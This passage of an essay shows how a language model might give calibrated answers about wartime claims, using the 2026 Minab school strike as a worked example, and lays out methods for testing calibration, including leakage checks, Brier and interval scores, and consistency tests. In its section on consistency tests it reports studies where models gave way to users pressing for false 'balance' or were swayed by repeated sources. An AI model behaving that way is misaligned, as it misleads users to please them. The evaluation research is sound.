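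1. *Identify the kinds of claim.* The headline says that an explosion happened, that 41 people died and that Arland was responsible. Each part needs its own estimate.
2. *Trace each part to its origin.* The toll comes from Borland's rescue service, and the accusation from its defence ministry, which had no one at the station.
3. *Date the information.* The articles appeared at two o'clock, but the rescue service counted the bodies at eleven. The time of the count is the one that matters.
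4. *Apply the expected direction of error.* A body count made during a search usually rises. A claim about enemy losses would usually need to come down, and an admission of one's own losses would usually need to go up.
5. *Check independence.* All ten outlets quote the same two offices, so they add almost nothing to each other. A hospital's own count or a resident's video would add more.
6. *State a range or a probability.* The toll will probably be between 40 and 250, and there is a 75% chance that Arland fired the missile.
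7. *Name what would change the answer.* The end of the search or a list of names would narrow the range. Identifiable fragments would move the 75%.

A model can't judge whether a toll is more likely too high or too low until it has established how old the toll is and how it was produced. It should check whether reports are independent before setting a range, because ten reports that share one source can otherwise make the range too narrow.

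Most readers need the estimate, its main source, the date and the biggest reason for doubt, so the final answer doesn't need to describe every step.

### Three answers about Minab

The drafts below answer the question "How many people died at the school in Minab, and who did it?" as of three dates in 2026, using only what was public by each date. They were written with hindsight, which could bias the ranges, so the ranges follow the rules of thumb given earlier for death tolls, and each draft explains any departure from them.

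On the evening of 28 February, a model could have answered:

> Iranian state media report 108 deaths at a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, but nobody independent has confirmed the toll. Rescuers are still searching, and the toll will probably rise. There is about an 80% chance that it will end up between 100 and 250. A US or Israeli weapon very likely hit the school (about 85%), because both countries are bombing Iran and the school is next to a naval base. A stray Iranian missile is also possible. Weapon fragments could show who fired, and a list of the victims' names would make the toll more certain.

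The answer begins with "Iranian state media report" because readers should know that the number comes from a warring party, which "reportedly" would hide. It includes "will probably rise" because the search was continuing and state media had already raised the toll six times that day. The bottom of the range is slightly below 108 in case officials had counted someone twice. The top is well below six times the toll, the multiple suggested for the first three hours, because rescuers had been digging for most of the day.

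"Deaths" is safer than "students", the word officials used, because staff may also have been killed. The answer also leaves out "schoolgirls". Hengaw described the building as a girls' school and the victims as schoolgirls, but two months later Iranian state television listed 73 boys and 47 girls, according to Dawn. A model couldn't have known this in February, but it could have followed OpenAI's 2025 advice to leave out a detail that is both uncertain and unnecessary.

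The lack of independent confirmation is a reason to treat the toll with caution, but it doesn't suggest that officials were lying. Hengaw said internet disruptions were making verification difficult. It also used maps and satellite images to place the school among several Revolutionary Guard facilities. The answer mentions the base because a model could have found it on maps that evening.

The 85% figure is a judgment based on the bombing campaign and the location. The answer says "US or Israeli" because no public evidence yet favoured either. Naming the United States would have been right, but only by luck. The answer mentions a stray Iranian missile because air defences sometimes hit their own side. It doesn't discuss intent because there was no evidence about it.

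By 12 March there was much more to go on:

> About 165 people died in the attack on the school in Minab on 28 February, most of them children. There is about an 80% chance that the true number is between 145 and 190. Iranian authorities have given totals of 168 and at least 175, but the breakdown they published on 3 March adds up to 150. A US missile almost certainly hit the school (about 95%). Video shows a Tomahawk hitting the base next door, and the United States is the only country in this war known to have Tomahawks. A preliminary US military inquiry reportedly reached the same conclusion, although President Trump has suggested that the missile was Iranian. The inquiry reportedly found that outdated targeting data led to the strike, so hitting the school was probably a mistake (about 80%). The full US report or a complete list of the victims' names could change these estimates.

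"About 165" stays close to 168, the official toll soon after the search ended. The newer figure of 175 came without a breakdown. The answer mentions the mismatch in the earlier breakdown to show why the range extends so far below the official figures. Human Rights Watch had reviewed lists with dozens of names and matched some to details on body bags and caskets. That made a largely invented toll very unlikely, but dozens of names couldn't confirm a toll of 168.

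The answer includes a number with "almost certainly" because readers interpret the phrase differently. It mentions Trump's suggestion because many users will have heard it, but only after the evidence and not as an equally plausible alternative.

The answer says "reportedly" twice because the inquiry's findings came from a *New York Times* report, not a published document. It gives 95% for US responsibility because that finding was damaging to the United States, but only 80% for a mistake. Outdated data was a convenient explanation, because a mistake looks better than a deliberate attack on a school.

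Calling the attack a mistake describes what the attackers intended but doesn't excuse them. Human Rights Watch said the findings showed a violation of the laws of war that went beyond a "blameless mistake". If a user asks whether the attack was legal, the model should report that view and attribute it to Human Rights Watch. The group also noted that a war crime requires criminal intent, meaning deliberate or reckless conduct, and the public evidence could not yet establish whether the attackers had it.

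On 28 April Iranian state television published a new breakdown, and the answer should have changed that day:

> Iran now says 155 people died in the attack on the school in Minab on 28 February: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. Earlier official totals were 168 and at least 175. The true number is probably between 150 and 170 (about 80%). A US missile almost certainly hit the school (about 95%). The attack was probably a mistake (about 80%). A preliminary US inquiry reportedly blamed outdated targeting data, though Iran's foreign minister has called the attack "calculated". The Pentagon has not published its findings, which could change the judgment that it was a mistake. An independent list of names could change the estimated death toll.

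The words "now says" show that the figure is new and comes from Iran. The answer includes the old totals because users will keep finding them in search results and may otherwise think the chatbot has made an error. Dawn compared the new toll only with "more than 175", so an answer based on that article alone would have left out the official figure of 168 and exaggerated the reduction.

This breakdown adds up to its total, unlike the one from March. Seven of the 120 children had apparently moved from the girls' count to the boys', which would fit ongoing work to identify the remains. The range extends further above 155 than below it because some of the people dropped from the count might have been real victims.

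The probability that it was a US missile stays at 95%, because a revised death toll is not evidence about who fired. It shouldn't rise to the 98% that today's evidence supports, because the head of US Central Command did not publicly link the incident to a US strike until May. The answer should include the foreign minister's accusation because intent was in dispute, but he offered no evidence with it that would change the 80% estimate.

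Some users will want a one-sentence answer. In April, that could have been "About 155 people died, most of them children, and a US missile almost certainly hit the school (about 95%)." A model that has to shorten an answer should cut supporting detail before it cuts any statement of uncertainty.

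## How to test whether a model is calibrated on war claims

A calibration test needs both true and false claims, claims from every party to a war, and a record of the model's confidence. Most audits of chatbots, such as NPR's, lack at least one of these. A researcher could do better by collecting claims as the parties first made them, saving the evidence available at set times, recording the model's answers, and scoring those answers against later reconstructions of events.

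### Collecting claims and freezing the evidence

The researcher should choose the claims before anyone knows how they will turn out. Choosing famous cases afterwards would fill the test with exposed lies, and a model could score well by distrusting everything. The researcher should instead pick days at random and record every factual claim that each party's ministries and spokesmen published on those days, with the exact wording and time. The researcher then splits each claim into its parts and writes down what would make each part true. "Arland has captured Velm" might become "Arland's troops controlled every main road into Velm at midnight on 4 May".

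UCDP's monthly data can supply some of the claims. According to Högbladh's codebook, archived versions go back to January 2018, with worldwide coverage since October 2020. Each entry includes the dates and headlines of the reports behind it, and coders can flag a source as vague or biased. But the monthly data contain only deadly events that probably happened, so they include few invented events and no towns captured without deaths. Claims of those two kinds have to come from the parties' own statements.

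For each claim, the researcher saves one pack of evidence three hours after the event, another after three days and a third after three months. Each pack holds the news reports, official statements and images that a chatbot could have found by then. It should contain full copies rather than links, because outlets edit their articles and a copy downloaded years later may differ from the original. UCDP doesn't supply the original texts of its sources, which are often copyrighted.

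The model sees one pack at a time, each in a fresh conversation. It gives a probability for a yes-or-no claim and an 80% range for a number. Asking several times and averaging the answers reduces random variation. The researcher should also ask the question as an ordinary user would, because a model might give 60% when asked for a probability but write "Arland fired the missile" when asked who fired it.

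Finally, the researcher weights each claim by how settled the later reconstruction is. A near-complete reconstruction might get a weight of 1, a well-documented one 0.8, a bounded one 0.5, a disputed one 0.2 and a permanently disputed one 0. These weights are arbitrary, so the researcher should check whether another reasonable set would change which model scores best. The researcher should also score disputed claims separately against each serious study.

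### Why the model must not know the outcome

*Leakage* means that a model has information from after the moment the test simulates. Suppose a researcher gives a model only the first day's reports from Bucha and asks who killed the civilians there. If the model was trained since then, its training data includes accounts of the satellite images and the United Nations inquiry. A correct answer would be weak evidence of how it handles a new massacre.

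Telling the model to ignore what it learned later does not solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the questions had been resolved before the models' training ended, and others afterwards. The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on questions whose answers they could have seen, and only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models have read so much about major political events.

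Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, so the older questions were not simply easier. The researchers also compared two models on questions from late 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's average error, measured by the Brier score explained below, was 0.136, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1. On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

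Under the instruction, the models kept their advantage even though at least 98% of the reasoning the researchers checked contained no open reference to later events. In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023. It gave a probability of 100% and explained that Turkey's and Hungary's parliaments had already ratified. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method that checks the individual claims in a model's answer and regenerates the answer without those that depend on later information. This method could catch the NATO answer, but it may miss knowledge that shifts a probability without appearing in the text.

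Search can also leak outcomes, even when limited by date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues searched for pages published before each of 393 forecasting questions opened (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, 2026). Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. One question, from November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a list of launches that was first published in 2017 but updated through 2023, and a 2016 article whose sidebar mentioned a launch in December 2023.

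Pages that leak the outcome can make a poor forecaster look good. On 93 questions, a model given only clean pages had an average Brier score of 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Pages with strong leaks cut the average to 0.108.

The order of search results can also reflect later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6" limited to articles from before 2020. The highly ranked results related to the United States, plausibly because of the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

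*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four defences: a date filter, a language model that checks the results for leaks, date limits on other tools, and a block on pages that announce outcomes. This is more careful than a date filter alone, but the language model can miss leaks. Copies of pages saved at the time are safer, if the tested model's training also ended before the event.

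The best approach is to question models during a war, as Suzgun and colleagues did with same-day news, then store the answers until later inquiry settles the claims. The toll of a single attack is often settled within months, which allows some early results, but by the time a war's full toll is known, the model will be obsolete. Researchers can get some results sooner by testing older models with downloadable weights on wars that began after the models were trained, though these results may show little about the latest chatbots.

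One can check for leakage by asking the model each question without the evidence pack. If it does much better than general knowledge of past wars would allow, its training data probably included the outcomes.

### Scoring probabilities and ranges

The usual measure for yes-or-no claims is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)².

Here *p* is the probability the model gave, and *y* is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A model that always assigns 50% scores 0.25.

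Suppose Arland and Borland make ten claims, of which five are true. A calibrated model gives an 80% probability to five of them, and four of those prove true. It gives 20% to the other five, and one proves true. Eight answers are 0.2 from the outcome, so each scores 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The other two are 0.8 away and score 0.64 each. The average score is 0.16.

For numbers, an *interval score* adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing the truth. Taking logarithms of the counts first means that being wrong by a factor of two costs the same whether 20 or 20,000 people died. For an 80% range from *l* to *u* and a true number *x*,

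interval score = (log *u* − log *l*) + 10 × miss.

The miss is zero if *x* lies inside the range. Otherwise it is the distance between log *x* and the log of the nearer end. An 80% range allows a 20% chance of missing, so the multiplier is 2 / 0.2 = 10. For a 90% range, it would be 20.

The next table applies the formula, with logarithms to base 10, to five invented claims.

| Claim | Figure claimed | Calibrated model's range | Later figure | Interval score |
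|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at a station, after three hours | 40 | 40 to 240 | 100 | 0.78 |
| Enemy tanks destroyed | 80 | 10 to 80 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Deaths at a market, after three days | 100 | 85 to 120 | 110 | 0.15 |
| Own soldiers killed | 50 | 50 to 300 | 200 | 0.78 |
| Deaths in a shelter, based on missing people | 500 | 50 to 550 | 40 | 2.01 |

Four of the five 80% ranges contain the later figure, which is the expected share. The shelter range is 1.04 wide and misses by 0.097, which adds a penalty of 0.97.

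Three other models show what the scores reward. The first gives every claim a probability of 100% and treats every claimed number as exact. The second rejects every claim and answers zero to every question about numbers. Because zero has no logarithm, those answers count as 1 here. If real counts include zeros, the researcher can add 1 to every count before taking logarithms. The third gives every claim a probability of 50% and every number a range of 1 to 10,000.

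| Model | Brier score, all ten claims | Brier score, five false claims only | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Believes everything | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.5 |
| Denies everything | 0.50 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 |

The calibrated model scores best on the full set, though not on the false claims alone. The model that always assigns 50% ranks second on the full set because it is never badly wrong, but its answers are useless to a reader.

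A Brier score rewards more than calibration, so the researcher should also check calibration directly, by grouping the answers by stated probability.

When the truth itself remains uncertain, the researcher can average over the possibilities. The later evidence gives a probability of about 85% that a Palestinian rocket caused the explosion at al-Ahli hospital. A model that gave probability *p* would have an expected Brier score of

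0.85 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.15 × *p*².

This score is lowest when *p* is 85%, at about 0.13. A model that gave 100% would score 0.15, so it could not gain by being more certain than the evidence allows. The 85% is a judgment, though, so a test should also report scores for other plausible values.

Death tolls need similar treatment. The researcher can use the software from Vesco and colleagues to draw many plausible tolls for an event, then average the model's interval score over the draws. If a list of the names of the dead exists, it should take precedence over the draws.

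### A trial during the war with Iran

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, March 2026) follows several of these steps. It covers 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, from the eve of the US-Israeli attack on Iran to Iran's apology to its neighbours. For each moment, Li, Li and Zhou compiled a pack of earlier articles from 12 news outlets. The pool of articles grew from 158 to 1,787, and a size limit removed the oldest ones from the later packs.

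They then put 42 checkable questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5. The questions were about what would happen next, such as whether Iran would retaliate or Britain would join the war. Two researchers extracted the probabilities from the answers by hand. An event counted as having happened if it had occurred by the time of writing, at least a week later.

The score was 1 minus the average distance between the probability and the outcome, so higher was better. The models averaged 0.72, ranging from 0.63 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Gemini and Qwen.

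| Subject of the questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Energy and the economy | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 0.74 |
| Spread of the war to other countries and targets | 0.67 |
| Political signals and Iran's leadership | 0.67 |

The models did best on economic questions, but some of those were easy. One was whether oil prices could become significantly more volatile after attacks on a refinery and a tanker. The models did worst on whether Iran would withdraw from its commitments not to develop nuclear weapons, where their probabilities were on average 82 percentage points away from the recorded outcome.

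The score of 0.72 is hard to interpret as a measure of calibration because the scoring method rewards overconfidence. On the ten invented claims, the calibrated model would score 0.68. If it replaced every 80% with 100% and every 20% with zero, its score would rise to 0.80, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.20. A model that always said 50% would score 0.50, and one that always said 100% would score the share of events that happened. Li, Li and Zhou acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the results. GPT-5.4's low score may therefore partly reflect caution.

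Later information also seems to have leaked into the evidence. On 28 February, just after the US-Israeli strikes, the models had to judge whether Iran would retaliate. Claude's answer mentioned Iranian missile strikes on American bases in five countries, which were the retaliation it was supposed to predict. It also named Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's new supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March. The war began after the model's training, so the most likely source is an article that an outlet updated after its listed publication time. Claude gave a probability of 95% and got the highest score of the five models on that question.

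Li, Li and Zhou asked each question only once and covered a single week of one war. They present the work mainly as a study of how models reason, not as a benchmark, and they released the models' answers for others to examine. Their questions were also about future events, and a model that predicts a counterattack well may still believe a ministry's claim about how many aircraft its forces shot down too readily.

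### Consistency tests that need no known truth

A researcher can find some errors without knowing what happened by changing one detail of the question or the evidence and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Researchers can run these tests on the first day of a war.

| Change | When the answer should stay the same | When it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the parties' names | The parties do not differ in any relevant way | Their track records, weapons or access to the site differ |
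| Change the language | The evidence is the same | A new search finds different evidence |
| Add reports from more outlets | They all repeat one source | They have their own witnesses |
| Add a correction | It is a routine denial | It withdraws evidence or gives a better count |

Each test needs cases where the model should change its answer as well as cases where it shouldn't. If a test had only the second kind, a model that always says 50% would pass it.

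Names are easiest to swap when the parties are invented. If a prompt describes only the day's events, swapping the names Arland and Borland should leave the probability unchanged. The researcher can then add track records. Given the track record described earlier, an announcement by Arland's ministry should raise the probability that a town has fallen from 40% to 61%. If Borland's ministry announces the same share of its real captures but claims a capture after only 5% of its failures, compared with Arland's 40%, its announcement should raise the probability to 93%. Swapping the names should therefore change the answer by 32 percentage points. A model that gave both claims 77% would look fair but would be ignoring the difference in track records.

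Real parties also differ in ways unrelated to honesty, such as the weapons they own. If the evidence includes the Tomahawk video from Minab, swapping the United States and Iran should change the answer completely.

Models can also fail by treating unlike cases alike. In *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, Kryshtal (2026) tested nine model configurations on 90 conversations about conflicts. In some conversations, users pressed for "balance" although international courts had already assigned responsibility. Five of the nine configurations failed in 80 to 100% of those conversations.

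A researcher who swaps one armed actor for another to test a model for bias should also try neutral edits, because some models change their answers even when an edit shouldn't matter. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, had language models sort events in Nigeria and Cameroon into categories such as battles and violence against civilians. In the Cameroonian test, a small Llama model changed its category after 11% of swaps between armed actors and 27% of neutral edits, so the 11% alone is not good evidence of bias.

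Loaded wording had a clearer effect. Across the models tested, adding "unprovoked" to descriptions of Nigerian events changed 21% of the categories the models assigned, compared with 4% for neutral edits. Adding "violating human rights" changed 67% in Cameroon, but that was only four of six cases. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because such phrases also add information. An "unprovoked" attack, for example, is less likely to be a battle. The general-purpose models in the study were small, and larger chatbots may be less affected by wording.

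A test for the effect of language needs two versions. In the first, the model gets the same evidence accurately translated into each language, and its probability should not change. In the second, it searches the web in each language and may find different accounts. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) notes growing evidence that Wikipedia's coverage of conflicts varies by language. If the model's answers agree across languages in the first version but not in the second, the sources are probably the cause. A good model should then search in both sides' languages, whichever language the user writes in.

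To test whether repetition sways a model, a researcher can show it one spokesman's claim, then the same claim repeated in five outlets. The probability the model gives the claim should not change. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested models with invented sources and found that repetition could make them switch to a source they had trusted less. Instructions in the prompt did not fix this well enough. Additional training taught the models to ignore repetition, but the training may not work as well on real news.

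A correction should undo the effect of the evidence it withdraws. Suppose a model gives a claim a 40% probability, then raises it to 80% after an outlet publishes a video. If the outlet then discovers that the video shows another town, the probability should return to about 40%. A corrected death toll should replace the old figure, not be averaged with it, if the new count is better. A denial from a ministry that denies every accusation should barely change the probability.

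### Objections to the test

Settled claims may not be typical. Investigators never reach some places, so a test might show only how well a model handles well-documented attacks. News coverage also has gaps. Vesco and colleagues cite a study which found that international news reported only 28.5% of deadly insurgent attacks in Afghanistan in 2008.

Researchers who choose claims before their outcomes are known can later see which ones remain unsettled. If inquiries settle four in five claims about cities but only one in five about villages, researchers can give each settled village claim four times the weight of a settled city claim. This works only if the settled village claims resemble the unsettled ones. Investigators could also do extra work on a small random sample of unsettled claims.

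The researcher should also report how much the unsettled claims could change the result. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to each of 100 claims, and inquiries settle 60 of them, of which 48 are true. The model is perfectly calibrated on those 60. Across all 100, the share of true claims would be 48% if the other 40 were all false and 88% if they were all true. The test can't rule out either extreme without further evidence.

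The judges might be biased as well. They may trust one side's human rights groups more than the other's, or pick the reconstruction that suits their politics. Writing the rules for each claim in advance and hiding the models' answers from the judges both limit this bias. Judges with different sympathies should work separately and publish their disagreements. If a model does well only with judges who favour one side, its score shouldn't count for much.

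Using a language model as the judge would not remove the bias. El Lahib and colleagues used one to rate how badly pages leaked later information, and it gave exactly the same rating as people 76% of the time. They also used that model to make the forecasts, and they warn that it could misread a page the same way in both roles.

There is also a statistical problem, because wars are few and the claims within each war are related. If a model trusts one ministry too much, it may get 50 claims wrong for a single reason. When every war contributes the same number of claims, the number of independent claims that a test is worth is roughly

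total claims ÷ [1 + (claims per war − 1) × correlation].

If a model's errors within a war have a correlation of 0.2, 100 claims from five wars give only about as much information as 21 independent claims. If a perfectly calibrated model gave each of the 100 claims an 80% probability, the share that proved true could easily fall anywhere from 63% to 97%. With 100 independent claims, the range would be 72% to 88%.

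The best remedy is to add claims from other wars rather than more from the same ones, and to report results for each war separately. Even a small test can expose a model that assigns high probability to every claim, since many of those claims will turn out to be false, but it can't reliably rank two good models with Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.17.

Finally, developers could train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident. The organisers should therefore publish the method and old questions but keep current questions secret. They can also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret file so that others can later check that nobody changed it. They should add new claims every month and send some to the chatbots as ordinary users' questions, so that a model can't easily recognise the test.

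Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to check them for bias, so the organisers should release each batch once its claims are settled. A developer could still train a model to give well-calibrated probabilities for new claims of the same kinds, but if those claims come from every side, the model could do so only by judging them better.
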